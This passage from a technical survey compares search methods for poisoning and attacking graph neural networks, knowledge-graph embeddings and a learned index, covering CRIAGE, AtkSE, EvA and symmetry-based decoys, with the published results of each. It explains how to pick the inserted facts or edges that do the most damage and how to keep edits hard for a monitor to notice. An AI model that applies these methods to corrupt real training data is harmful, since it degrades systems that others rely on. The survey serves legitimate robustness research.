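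Zhang, Wang and Wang present this as a problem with standard projected gradient descent, but they argue from the example and don't compare early rounding with late rounding. The problem doesn't apply to Xu and colleagues' version, which keeps fractional weights until the end. The greedy attack on integer weights also avoids it, because each step is a whole edit.

### Keeping the edits valid

A decoded edit can have the right form and still be useless because the fact is already in the graph. If the graph stores each fact once, adding it again changes nothing. The factor $1-p$ in the CRIAGE estimate discourages this, but a decoder can still return an existing fact. When the attacker optimises several vectors together, two may also decode to the same fact and waste part of the budget. The attacker can detect both problems by looking up each decoded fact, and can then move on to the next candidate.

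Duplicates are legitimate in other kinds of data. Naveiro and colleagues allow copying records as a form of attack and, in the simulated regression, limit each record to two copies. In transaction networks, repeated payments between two accounts are normal. More than half of the connected account pairs in Heijmans and colleagues' money-laundering data have several transactions, and these pairs account for over 91% of all transactions. Heijmans and colleagues therefore give every transaction its own variables instead of using an ordinary adjacency matrix, which would merge all payments between two accounts into one entry.

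The attacker can enforce some rules during the search. Heijmans and colleagues prevent a transaction from being redirected to its current sender or recipient by setting the scores of both to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities exactly zero. On the laundering data, they also let the attacker redirect only illicit transactions, and only to other criminal accounts. Such rules are easy to apply before the first gradient step when each possible edit has its own variable. A free vector has no entry for a particular fact, so the attacker can check most rules only after decoding, when the best valid fact may be far from the vector. For text, even a valid sequence of tokens may change when software converts it to text and tokenises it again.

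Other rules enter the loss as penalties. In tests on artificial graphs, Heijmans and colleagues penalised changes in the number of two-step and three-step cycles, which a monitoring system might track. A small penalty greatly reduced these changes and weakened the attack by less than one percentage point. A larger penalty reduced them only slightly further but weakened the attack considerably.

Rules about entity types may limit the attacker more. ROAR adds a fact only if the graph already contains the same relation between entities of the same two categories. This rule would exclude (Al Jazira Club, playsFor, Violante Bavaria) and many of the other edits that Pezeshkpour and colleagues' search tends to produce, because most of those edits change the object's apparent type. An attacker who must follow the rule should remove the forbidden facts before searching, because otherwise the gradient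 may lead to a region where every nearby fact breaks it.

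## Why can the gradient point to the wrong edit, and what repairs it?

The gradient describes only tiny changes in an edit's weight, but the attacker has to move that weight from 0 to 1. The slope at 0 can have the opposite sign to the full change, and the slopes of separate edits contain no information about how those edits interact. Even a decoder with no rounding error can't correct these two problems.

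### When the slope has the wrong sign

Suppose an attacker can add one of two edges, A or B, to a graph. As the weight $x$ of the chosen edge rises from 0 to 1, the damage is

$$D_A(x)=0.5x-\max(0,2x-1),\qquad D_B(x)=-0.2x+\max(0,2x-1)$$

The second term in each function models a neural network unit that stays off until the edge weight passes one half. At $x=0$ the unit is off, and the slopes are 0.5 for A and −0.2 for B, so a gradient search adds A. At $x=1$ the damage is −0.5 for A and 0.8 for B. The attacker has therefore improved the victim's predictions by adding A, when adding B would have harmed them.

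The error disappears if the damage changes linearly between 0 and 1, and grows with the curvature. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, plotted the gradient over this interval for four edges of real graphs. It varied smoothly but substantially. The usual gradient overstated the average slope for three edges and understated it for the fourth.

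### When edits interfere with each other

Now suppose that two edits have weights $x$ and $y$ and that the damage is $x+y-3xy$. Each edit alone does damage of 1, but together they do −1. The gradient at (0, 0) is (1, 1) because the product term has no slope there. An attacker who picks both edits from this one gradient therefore does worse than one who makes no edits.

Something similar can happen in a two-layer graph neural network, where each node also receives features from its neighbours' neighbours. Linking node $u$ to a node $v$ of another class pulls $u$ towards the wrong class. Linking $v$ to a node $w$ of $u$'s class makes $v$ easier to misclassify. But if the attacker adds both edges, $w$'s features also reach $u$ through $v$ and help the network classify $u$ correctly.

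Recomputing the gradient after every edit, as Zügner and Günnemann do, prevents this mistake in the example. Once the first edit is in place, the slope for the second is −2, so the attacker leaves it out. Recomputing doesn't help when the damage is $-0.1x-0.1y+1.2xy$. The two edits together do damage of 1.0, but either one alone does −0.1, so a search that adds one edit at a time never makes the first.

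### How much the errors matter on graphs

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, looked for both errors in test-time attacks on Cora-ML. For each node, they sampled possible edges at that node, flipped them separately and in pairs, and compared the changes in a trained network's loss with the gradient. They found several cases of each error for every node and concluded that the errors are not rare. But they give no rate, and several cases per node could be a very small fraction, because each node has 2,809 possible edges and about 3.9 million pairs of them.

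An older experiment is more informative about single edits. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) attacked trained node classifiers by deleting one edge within two steps of the target node. They also tried every permitted deletion, which gives the best result any such attack can reach. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in per cent. Finance is a graph of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards, and the other three are citation networks.

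| Choice of deletion | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.6 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 88.7 |
| Random | 67.6 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 87.4 |
| Largest gradient | 63.0 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 86.3 |
| Genetic search | 63.7 | 71.2 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Every deletion tried | 62.5 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 85.2 |

Edits chosen by the gradient achieved 93% to 95% of the largest possible drop on the citation networks, and about 68% on Finance. The wrong-sign error therefore weakens the attack little when the attacker deletes a single edge near one node, at least on small graphs.

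The gradient did much worse when Dai and colleagues attacked networks that classify whole graphs by their number of separate pieces. For graphs of 15 to 20 nodes and a network with four rounds of message passing, accuracy was 98.9% without an attack, 95.8% after the gradient attack and 95.1% after random changes. A genetic search brought it down to 65.3%. Dai and colleagues suggest that the network's last step, which pools all the node vectors into one, spreads the gradient so evenly that most edges have similar slopes. If so, the slopes could be accurate and still give little help in choosing an edit.

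### Checking a shortlist

The simplest repair is to use the gradient only to pick a shortlist, then score the shortlisted edits more accurately. AtkSE, the poisoning attack that Liu and colleagues built in 2022, does this for every edge it flips:

1. Train a substitute model on the current graph and compute the gradient for every pair of nodes.
2. Discard the pairs whose gradient has the wrong sign for a flip, and keep the 64 steepest of the rest.
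3. Set each shortlisted edge's weight to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 in turn, without retraining, and average the five slopes.
4. Flip the edge with the most harmful average.

Liu and colleagues call the third step edge discrete sampling. For edge A in the example, the five slopes average −0.7, close to the true change of −0.5, so the attacker rejects it. For edge B they would average 1.0, close to the true 0.8, but the second step has already discarded B. The method therefore filters out bad edits that the gradient favored but doesn't recover good edits discarded in the second step.

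The sampling also seems unnecessary. With the model's parameters fixed, the average slope of the loss between edge values 0 and 1 equals the change in loss from flipping the edge, which a single forward pass measures exactly. AtkSE handles 16 edges at a time, so a shortlist of 64 takes 20 forward passes and 20 backward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, this takes about as long as 60 forward passes, while flipping the 64 edges one by one would take 64. Neither method measures the loss after retraining on the flipped graph.

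Liu and colleagues tested AtkSE with a budget of 5% of the edges and an attacker who knew the training labels but not the victim's architecture. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a graph convolutional network trained on each poisoned graph. The baseline is Zügner and Günnemann's full meta-gradient attack.

| Attack | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 84.0 | 69.9 | 95.4 |
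| Full meta-gradient | 75.8 | 76.2 | 60.4 | 75.8 |
| AtkSE without the shortlist and sampling | 74.6 | 75.3 | 60.4 | 72.4 |
| AtkSE | 73.7 | 74.0 | 59.5 | 71.5 |

They repeated the tests on GraphSage, another kind of graph network. Across the eight combinations of dataset and network, AtkSE lowered accuracy by an average of about 1.3 points more than the meta-gradient attack, though it did worse on PolBlogs with GraphSage. Removing the shortlist and sampling weakened AtkSE, raising accuracy by 0.8 points on average. That is a small effect, since the standard deviations over ten runs were mostly between 0.3 and 1 point.

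AtkSE's other parts deal with noise in the gradient. When Liu and colleagues retrained the substitute 500 times from different random parameters, one edge's gradient averaged 0.007 and another's 0.004, but the two distributions overlapped, so a single training run could rank the edges in the wrong order. AtkSE therefore adds 80% of the previous round's accumulated gradient to each new gradient. Removing this step weakened the attack by 0.9 points, slightly more than removing the shortlist did. On these graphs, the randomness of training seems to hurt the attack as much as the curvature between 0 and 1 does.

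### How long should the shortlist be?

A stricter version would retrain the model once for every edit on the shortlist. Choosing each flip would then take one training run for the gradient and $K$ more for a shortlist of $K$ edits. The table applies this to Cora-ML, which has 3.9 million possible flips, with a budget of 400 flips and an assumed two seconds per training run.

The last two columns show roughly how often the shortlist would contain the best single flip if the gradient scores and the true effects followed a joint normal distribution with the given correlation.

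| Shortlist | Training runs | Time | Best flip included, correlation 0.9 | Best flip included, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unchecked | 400 | 13 minutes | 20% | 2% |
| 8 | 3,600 | 2 hours | 50% | 8% |
| 64 | 26,000 | 14 hours | 80% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 400,000 | 9 days | 99% | 55% |
| All flips | 1.6 billion | 100 years | 100% | 100% |

A shortlist of 64 is a good compromise at a correlation of 0.9 but a poor one at 0.7. In Pezeshkpour and colleagues' retraining test on Nations, plain gradient comparisons had correlations far below 0.7, so an attacker can't assume the correlation will be high.

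The normal distribution also makes the errors look more random than they are. Edge B has a negative slope, so a shortlist of any length that requires a positive slope will exclude it. An attacker could add a few dozen random edits to the list, but with millions of candidates these will rarely include the best one. Checking edits one at a time also misses pairs that work only together.

### Valid edits forward, continuous weights backward

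In *From Bi-Level to One-Level*, Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2022) poisoned the graphs used to train anomaly detectors, and criticised both usual gradient methods. A greedy attack with a budget of $B$ flips takes only $B$ optimisation steps. A full relaxation can take as many steps as necessary, but it measures the damage on graphs with fractional edges, which may differ from the damage on any valid graph.

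BinarizedAttack gives every pair of nodes a hidden weight between 0 and 1. In the forward pass, the attacker flips only the pairs whose weight is at least one half and computes the loss on the resulting valid graph. In the backward pass, the attacker treats the weights as continuous, takes a gradient step and clips them to that range. Researchers had already used this trick to train neural networks whose parameters can only be −1 or 1.

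The attacker replaces the budget with a penalty on the sum of the weights. They run the search with several penalty strengths and keep the most damaging valid graph found for each number of flips, so the result needs no decoding at the end.

Each forward pass must also include the effect of retraining. Zhu and colleagues use a linear two-layer network as the substitute and replace its usual loss with a weighted squared error plus a small penalty on the parameters. The ridge regression formula then gives the best parameters, and the attacker can differentiate through it instead of running a training loop.

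In the example, suppose edge A's hidden weight starts at 0.4. Its slope of 0.5 pushes the weight past one half, so the forward pass adds the edge. The slope at $x=1$ is −1.5, so the weight falls back. By then the attacker has measured the damage on a valid graph containing A, seen that it went down, and can keep the graph without A.

Edge B is again the harder case. If its weight starts at 0.4, the slope of −0.2 moves it towards 0, and the forward pass never includes the edge. If it starts at 0.6, the forward pass includes B, and the slope of 1.8 keeps it in. Zhu and colleagues report that BinarizedAttack outperforms both older methods, but it still follows local slopes, so whether it keeps an edit can depend on the edit's starting weight.

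### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search doesn't use the gradient. In EvA, the test-time attack of Akhondzadeh and colleagues, each candidate is a list of edges to flip that uses the full budget. The attacker starts with 1,024 random lists and measures the victim model's accuracy on each edited graph. To make the next generation, the attacker repeatedly draws two lists at random, keeps the more damaging one as a parent, and splices parents together into new lists. Each edge in a new list then has a 1% chance of being swapped for another. The search runs for 500 generations.

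Because the attacker scores whole lists of edits, the score includes every interaction between them. The search also needs no gradient, so it can minimise accuracy directly, even though accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. The attacker biases the random swaps towards edges that touch nodes the victim still classifies correctly, since further edits aimed at a misclassified node would use up the budget without lowering accuracy.

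The baseline is PRBCD, the gradient attack from *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* that optimises random blocks of the adjacency matrix. The table shows the accuracy of a graph convolutional network on Cora-ML. Its accuracy before the attack was 81.1%. The budget is a share of the edges that touch the attacked nodes.

| Attack | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBCD | 73.2 | 66.5 | 58.5 | 47.2 |
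| Genetic search on cross-entropy | 76.7 | 72.5 | 68.8 | 63.3 |
| EvA | 69.0 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 35.4 |

Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack, averaged over their experiments. The middle row shows that a genetic search that maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, does worse than PRBCD, because it uses edits to make already misclassified nodes even more wrong. Replacing gradients with search therefore doesn't explain EvA's advantage by itself. In an ablation at the 5% budget, changing the objective of a basic genetic search from cross-entropy to accuracy reduced the model's accuracy under attack from 78.9% to 54.0%, most of the way to EvA's result.

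PRBCD also avoids cross-entropy, using a smoother loss based on the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran EvA with a loss of this kind, it did only slightly worse than with accuracy, so the objective can't explain the whole difference between the two methods. They suspect that PRBCD gets stuck in local optima. This fits the results, but the effect is hard to separate from that of the two gradient errors.

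The attacks on single nodes give clearer evidence about interactions between edits. PRBCD did better than EvA with a budget of one edge, but worse with two or more. With up to ten edges, EvA failed on 2 nodes and PRBCD failed on 16. This is what we would expect if the gradient is adequate for one edit and gets worse as edits combine, but it doesn't prove that interactions are the cause.

EvA evaluates up to 512,000 edited graphs per attack, while PRBCD takes 600 gradient steps on blocks of 500,000 node pairs. EvA's evaluations are fast because it can join many edited graphs into one large graph and process them together on an Nvidia H100. On Pubmed, which has 19,717 nodes, the two attacks performed about equally well when each had less than a minute. More time or memory improved EvA but made almost no difference to PRBCD.

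Evolutionary search also has trouble with large graphs. On a citation graph of 169,000 nodes, with a 1% budget, EvA reduced the victim model's accuracy to 66.9%, while PRBCD reduced it to 66.3%. When the attacker split the target nodes into 98 groups and attacked them in sequence, EvA reduced accuracy to 61.1%. Splitting the targets also strengthened PRBCD, but not enough to match EvA.

All these results come from attacks on trained models. A poisoner who copied EvA would need a training run for each of the 512,000 evaluations. That would take 12 days at two seconds per run, which is tolerable for a small citation graph, but 58 years at an hour per run.

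### A poisoning problem with a known optimum

On most real data, nobody knows the best set of edits, so it's hard to tell how close a search came to it. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) studies a case simple enough to solve exactly, an attack on a learned index. This database structure predicts a key's position in a sorted list, here by fitting a straight line to the keys and their ranks. The attacker inserts unused whole numbers between the smallest and largest key to make the line fit badly, which slows lookups. Each inserted key raises the rank of every larger key by one.

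The best-fit line has a formula, so the attacker can compute the exact effect of any insertion. A search that adds one key at a time can therefore miss better edits only because insertions interact. For a single insertion, Sato and colleagues proved that the best position is always next to an existing key. As the new key moves across the gap between two existing keys, the error never rises and then falls, so its maximum is at one end of the gap, and the attacker only needs to check the ends of each gap.

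One of their examples for two insertions has the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39. The table gives the mean squared error of the line, calculated from their formula.

| Choice of two keys | Keys added | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.128 |
| Two best single scores | 12 and 37 | 0.391 |
| Greedy, rescoring after the first | 12, then 10 | 0.560 |
| Best pair | 37 and 38 | 0.602 |

On their own, 12 and 37 are almost equally good, with errors of 0.2984 and 0.2978. The greedy attacker therefore takes 12 and can no longer reach the best pair. The attacker who relies on the scores of single keys does far worse. One extra key near each end of the list makes the ranks climb faster at both ends, which a tilted line can partly follow. Two extra keys in the same place create a steep local climb that the line can't follow.

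To see how typical this is, Sato and colleagues computed the true optimum for 3,000 small problems with 50 keys and up to five insertions. This was possible because of a theorem that every inserted key in an optimal attack touches an existing key, directly or through an unbroken run of other inserted keys. That leaves at most 88 million sets of five to check, compared with about 6 trillion if the keys span a range of 1,000. The greedy attack always reached at least 93.3% of the optimal error.

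The optimum is infeasible to compute for 1,000 keys, so they compared the greedy attack with an upper bound. To derive the bound, they let the attacker insert the same number several times and reuse existing keys. Relaxing the rule against duplicates makes the best attack easier to bound. This relaxation has little in common with an embedding search, because every inserted key is still a whole number and the attacker follows no gradient through a space of vectors.

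On the 3,000 small problems, the final bound was at most 9.2% above the true optimum, so allowing duplicates added at most that much. The difference grows when the keys nearly fill their range, because the ban on duplicates then rules out more positions. On the larger problems, the greedy attack reached at least 80% of the bound and 97% on average.

As in the shortlist idea, the relaxed solution can also narrow the search for valid keys, which are then scored exactly. Sato and colleagues noticed that the best attacks usually put their keys in at most three runs, one at each end of the list and one in between. Their fast method solves the relaxed problem for the number of keys in each run, then tries every useful position for the middle run under the original rules. On the small problems, it reached at least 99.8% of the optimum and took about 20 times as long as the greedy attack.

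### The same errors in enumeration

An attacker who enumerates false facts one at a time and adds the top few makes the mistake shown in the second row of that table. Greedy rescoring reduces the loss but can still miss the best set, as the third row shows.

Evolutionary search would also be fast enough to use on a knowledge graph. Scoring a set of eight additions jointly with a CRIAGE-style estimate takes about 700,000 operations, so 512,000 evaluations would take three or four seconds at the rate assumed earlier. No one has published an experiment that tries this, and the result would depend on how accurate the estimate is for a group of additions.

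The CRIAGE estimate overrates long vectors. This error drives the free-vector search toward ever longer vectors, and it also affects enumeration. If the graph in the two-dimensional example also contained facts with the vectors (−3, −3) and (−10, −10), enumeration would choose (−10, −10), although (−3, −3) does more damage. But enumeration can't choose a vector longer than the longest one in the graph.

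A shortlist also repairs this. For each of the 64 facts with the best estimates, the attacker can solve the logistic regression for the object's embedding exactly instead of taking a single Newton step. On a graph like YAGO3-10 this should take a few minutes per target, since each regression has only 200 unknowns and converges in a few steps. The remaining error comes from holding every other embedding fixed, and the attacker can remove it only by retraining on the shortlisted facts.

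## Which search finds more damaging edits to knowledge graphs?

No published experiment compares gradient search with enumeration on a knowledge graph while keeping everything else the same. In 2019, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that their gradient attack clearly beat random additions. When Bhardwaj and colleagues re-ran it on other graphs in 2021, it did about as much damage as adding random facts. The attacks that beat it that year score short lists of facts or entities, but they also use different scores and candidate sets, so their success doesn't show which search is better.

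### CRIAGE against its own controls

Pezeshkpour and colleagues added one false fact to the training data for each test fact, retrained the model, and measured the ranks again. They compared the full attack, CRIAGE-Add, with two controls. The Random Attack adds a random fact about the target's object. The Opposite Attack skips the search and feeds $-z$, the target's vector with every sign reversed, to the same inverter network.

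A variant called CRIAGE-FT looks for a false fact that raises the score of the wrong answer ranked just below the target. CRIAGE-Best makes whichever of the two edits has the larger estimated effect. The table gives Hits@1 in per cent over all test facts.

| Facts added | YAGO3-10, DistMult | YAGO3-10, ConvE | WN18, DistMult | WN18, ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 41.2 | 93.1 | 93.3 |
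| Random | 34.9 | 38.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| Opposite | 33.2 | 38.0 | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| CRIAGE-Add | 29.1 | 36.9 | 86.4 | 87.8 |
| CRIAGE-FT | 27.7 | 33.2 | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| CRIAGE-Best | 26.9 | 31.9 | 77.9 | 79.1 |

For DistMult on YAGO3-10, CRIAGE-Add lowers Hits@1 by 7.9 points, compared with 2.1 for random additions. The Opposite Attack is a better control than random additions because it uses the same decoder as CRIAGE-Add but reverses the vector's signs instead of searching. CRIAGE-Add beats it by 4.1 points in this setting and by only about one point in each of the others. On WN18 with DistMult, reversing the signs gives an attacker most of the advantage over random additions. The control is also weaker than it looks for ConvE, because ConvE's real vectors have no negative entries, so the decoder has to handle a kind of vector that was absent from its training.

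CRIAGE-FT lowers Hits@1 further than CRIAGE-Add in every comparison. Pezeshkpour and colleagues explain that no facts in the graph support the rival's score, so it is easier to change. CRIAGE-FT is also well suited to lowering Hits@1 because the target loses first place as soon as one rival scores higher. MRR also reflects how far the target falls, and on YAGO3-10 with DistMult, CRIAGE-Add lowers it slightly further (to 0.379, against 0.387 for CRIAGE-FT).

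### Why the uncertain targets fall further

The paper's headline drops in Hits@1, up to 50.7 points on YAGO3-10 and 27.3 on WN18, come from a smaller test. For each graph, Pezeshkpour and colleagues picked the 100 test facts that the model ranked first by the narrowest margins. With DistMult on YAGO3-10, CRIAGE-Add cut Hits@1 on these facts from 100 to 58, and CRIAGE-Best cut it to 49.3. On WN18, they cut it to 81.2 and 72.7, respectively.

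Part of the reason is that all 100 facts start in first place, so all of them can lose it, whereas DistMult already ranks a wrong answer first for 63% of the full YAGO3-10 test set. The margins are also thin, so a small change in score is enough to put a competing answer first.

Retraining probably contributes as well. These facts ranked first by a narrow margin in one training run, and a second run on the same data would rank some of them second. Over the whole test set, such changes mostly cancel because other facts move up, but in a set where every fact starts in first place, they can only lower Hits@1. Random additions took 12.4 points off the uncertain YAGO3-10 facts, six times as much as off the full test set. Pezeshkpour and colleagues don't report a run retrained on unedited data, so their results don't show how much of the 12.4-point drop the random additions caused.

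It is therefore fairer to compare CRIAGE-Add with random additions. It does 29.6 points more damage than they do on the uncertain facts of YAGO3-10 and 9.2 points more on those of WN18, which is still a substantial effect.

### Deleting the most similar fact

In one of their two 2021 studies, Bhardwaj and colleagues chose deletions by instance attribution, a family of methods for finding the training records on which a prediction depends. Their simplest method compares facts by their feature vectors. For DistMult, the feature vector of a fact is the list of products that the model would normally add up to get the score:

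$$f(s,r,o)=e_s\circ e_r\circ e_o$$

The attacker computes this vector for the target and for every training fact that shares an entity with it, then deletes the fact whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the target's. Other versions compare the vectors by Euclidean distance or dot product, or compare the two facts' loss gradients, and the most elaborate version is the influence function.

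If the target is the fact from the first section whose products were 2 and −1, a neighbouring fact with features (4, −2) points in the same direction, so its cosine similarity is 1. A second neighbour, with features (10, 8), has a cosine similarity of only 0.42, but its dot product with the target is 12, against 10 for the first. An attacker who used the dot product would delete the second fact, the wrong one, because its vector is long. This may be why the dot product did so badly in the experiments, leaving an MRR of 0.89 on WN18RR, compared with 0.25 for cosine similarity.

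For each model and graph, Bhardwaj and colleagues drew 100 targets at random from the test facts that the model ranked first. They allowed one edit per target, to a fact involving the target's subject or object, and retrained the model with the same settings. The table shows DistMult's MRR on the targets, which was 1.00 before the attack.

| Edit chosen by | WN18RR, deleting | FB15k-237, deleting | WN18RR, adding | FB15k-237, adding |
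|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, near the target | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Chance, anywhere | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| CRIAGE | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Zhang and colleagues' 2019 score | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Influence function | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The deletion results can't be evidence against gradient search, because CRIAGE enumerates deletions. On WN18RR it scored every candidate but left an MRR of 0.73, so the scores themselves must be weak. CRIAGE's good rankings in the 2019 retraining test came from dense graphs and ten-dimensional embeddings, while WN18RR is sparse and the models tested on it had 200 dimensions. The wrong sign in the published deletion formula also does the most harm when an object has few facts.

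CRIAGE assumes that the victim model is trained with binary cross-entropy, but Bhardwaj and colleagues' main models used a different loss. To check whether this mismatch explained CRIAGE's weaker results, they repeated the deletions on DistMult models trained with binary cross-entropy. On WN18RR, CRIAGE improved a little, to 0.67, while cosine similarity reached 0.12. They report no such check for additions.

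Symmetry may explain much of the success of cosine similarity. DistMult gives a fact and its reverse the same feature vector, since the order of multiplication doesn't matter. If the target is $(a,r,b)$ and the training graph contains $(b,r,a)$, the reversed fact has a similarity of exactly 1 and the attacker deletes it. Relations in WN18RR such as "derivationally related form" hold in both directions, so the training graph probably contains the reverse of many targets. The 2019 version of CRIAGE could not have deleted these reversed facts, because it considers only facts with the same object as the target. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave every method the same neighbourhood, which should have removed that restriction, but they don't report how often each method found the reversed fact.

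For ConvE on WN18RR, choosing edits by cosine similarity left the MRR at 0.87, no better than choosing a random neighbour (0.82), while choosing them by comparing gradients lowered it to 0.17. The study has no ConvE results for CRIAGE because the Hessian was singular.

### How much of the drop is retraining?

Adding 100 random facts to FB15k-237, which has 272,115 training facts, lowered DistMult's MRR on the targets from 1.00 to 0.66. So few unrelated facts can hardly have caused that drop. As with the uncertain facts of 2019, the targets ranked first in one particular training run, and many would not have ranked first in another.

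The best additions on this graph, with a published drop of 39%, therefore lower MRR by only 0.04 more than random facts added near the target. Hits@1 was 0.50 after random additions, 0.50 after CRIAGE's additions, and 0.45 after the influence function's. With 100 targets, a Hits@1 near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.035 to 0.05, depending on how closely each target's two ranks agree. The tables also don't report the spread over repeated training runs, so these differences could easily be chance.

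The effect of choosing which facts to add is much clearer on WN18RR. Random additions barely changed the MRR there, so nearly all of the drop to 0.89 must come from the choice of facts. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the larger effects on WN18RR to its sparseness, since a prediction that rests on a few facts is easier to change with one edit.

### Turning a deletion into an addition

Attribution methods can score only facts that the graph already contains, so Bhardwaj and colleagues build each addition from the fact they would choose to delete. They find the most influential fact near the target, keep its relation and the entity it shares with the target, and replace the other entity with the one whose embedding is least similar to it. If the most influential fact is that Ferdinand Maria is Violante Bavaria's father, the attacker keeps Violante and the relation and replaces Ferdinand Maria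 with the least similar entity.

The replacement rule makes the search very small. FB15k-237, filtered to 14,505 entities, has 237 relations, which gives 3.4 million combinations of relation and entity for each side of the target. The rule requires one similarity score for each neighbouring fact and then 14,505 comparisons between entities. But the attacker never estimates the new fact's effect, relying instead on the intuition that a contradictory fact weakens the influential one.

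The intuition fails for TransE. On WN18RR, random additions near the target lowered MRR to 0.76, and the best attribution method lowered it to 0.77. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the influential facts mostly used hierarchical relations such as "has part". Deleting one of these facts breaks the hierarchy above the target, but adding one with a different parent leaves a hierarchy that the model can still use. The evidence is limited because TransE ranked only 15 test facts first on this graph.

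### Decoys built from symmetry, inversion and composition

In their other 2021 study, Bhardwaj and colleagues attacked the target's rank by promoting a decoy, a wrong answer that should overtake the right one. For the target $(s,r,o)$, a decoy on the object side is $(s,r,o')$. The attacker can't add the decoy itself, because the filtered evaluation strikes out known facts before ranking. Instead the attacker adds facts from which the model will infer the decoy:

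- **Symmetry:** add $(o',r,s)$, the decoy reversed.
- **Inversion:** add $(o',r_i,s)$, where $r_i$ is the relation that comes closest to being the inverse of $r$, as "is owned by" is of "owns".
- **Composition:** add $(s,r_1,o'')$ and $(o'',r_2,o')$, two steps that together imply the decoy.

Suppose the attacker wants Al Jazira Club, a football club, to outrank Violante Bavaria as Princess Henriette's child. The symmetry edit adds the false fact (Al Jazira Club, hasChild, Princess Henriette). DistMult always gives a fact and its reverse the same score, so the better the model fits the false fact, the higher it scores the club as Henriette's child. The attacker can therefore predict that the club's score will rise without estimating the edit's effect, but whether it rises past Violante's depends on training.

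Symmetry fixes the relation and one of the entities, so the attacker only has to choose $o'$. On FB15k-237, this leaves 14,505 candidates instead of 3.4 million. Inversion adds a scan of 237 relations. Composition would leave about $10^{13}$ combinations of two relations and two entities, so the attacker splits the choice into stages. The attacker first searches 56,169 pairs of relations for the one whose combined embedding is closest to that of $r$, then groups the possible middle entities into clusters to choose a decoy, and finally chooses the middle entity. Each stage is a short enumeration, but a poor choice at one stage limits all the later ones.

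Bhardwaj and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the decoy. One takes the wrong answer ranked just below the target, as CRIAGE-FT does. Another takes the entity whose embedding is furthest from the right answer's. The third looks for the entity that most violates the pattern, using a soft truth score that for symmetry is

$$\phi=p(o',r,s)\,p(s,r,o')-p(o',r,s)+1$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for a fact. The attacker takes the entity with the lowest score. For DistMult the two probabilities are always equal, so the score becomes $p^2-p+1$, which is lowest at $p=0.5$. The rule therefore picks a decoy that the model is unsure about, whatever the pattern. On WN18RR it left DistMult with an MRR of 0.66, compared with 0.61 for the closest rival and 0.57 for the most distant entity.

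The attacker targeted every test fact that the model ranked tenth or better, and promoted one decoy on each side. The table shows the MRR on WN18RR, with the best way of choosing decoys for each pattern. CRIAGE doesn't apply to TransE or to ComplEx, a version of DistMult that uses complex numbers.

| Added facts | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
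| Random, near the target | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| CRIAGE | 0.87 | – | 0.90 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues' 2019 score | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Symmetry | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Inversion | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Composition | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

CRIAGE did run on ConvE in this study, but it performed no better than random additions. On FB15k-237, symmetry edits lowered DistMult's MRR from 0.61 to 0.46 and ConvE's to 0.51, while CRIAGE's edits left them at 0.54 and 0.56, respectively.

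Edits based on inversion did little damage, probably because the makers of both graphs had removed inverse relations. Edits based on composition improved TransE's predictions, raising the MRR from 0.36 to 0.53. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the decoys ranked higher too, and suggest that the model learned a pattern from the added facts that helped it with every answer.

Symmetry edits are also outside the 2019 candidate set. CRIAGE could originally add only facts of the form $(s',r',o)$, which excludes both $(o',r,s)$ and its subject-side counterpart, $(o,r,s')$. Even a perfect enumeration of the 4.56 million additions for a YAGO3-10 target would miss them.

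### Attacks from 2024 to 2026

Most later attacks still use structure and scoring. In *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024) attacked the accuracy of the whole model. Their attacker sees neither the test facts nor the victim model, and first learns logical rules from the graph, such as "someone born in a place is born in the country that contains it". For deletions, the attacker removes facts that the most reliable rules imply. For additions, the attacker further corrupts unreliable rules by swapping one relation, then adds facts that follow from the corrupted rules.

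With a budget of 10% of the training facts, the rule-based additions lowered DistMult's MRR on WN18RR from 0.393 to 0.244, while random additions left it at 0.396. In one of the few experiments in this field that change a single part of the search, Zhao and colleagues swapped in a random relation, and the MRR was 0.399. The damage appeared only when the new relation often occurs with the same entities as the old one, because otherwise the corrupted rule rarely matches anything in the graph.

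They also adapted two of Bhardwaj and colleagues' attribution methods, using random training facts as stand-ins for the unknown targets and TransE as the substitute model. With 10% of WN18RR deleted, both methods did less damage than random deletion. DistMult's MRR fell to 0.355 after random deletions, 0.360 with gradient similarity, 0.370 with cosine similarity and 0.334 with the rules. A method that finds the right fact to delete for a known target can therefore be poor at lowering performance overall. One possible reason is that facts very similar to other training facts are often redundant, so deleting them removes less information from the graph.

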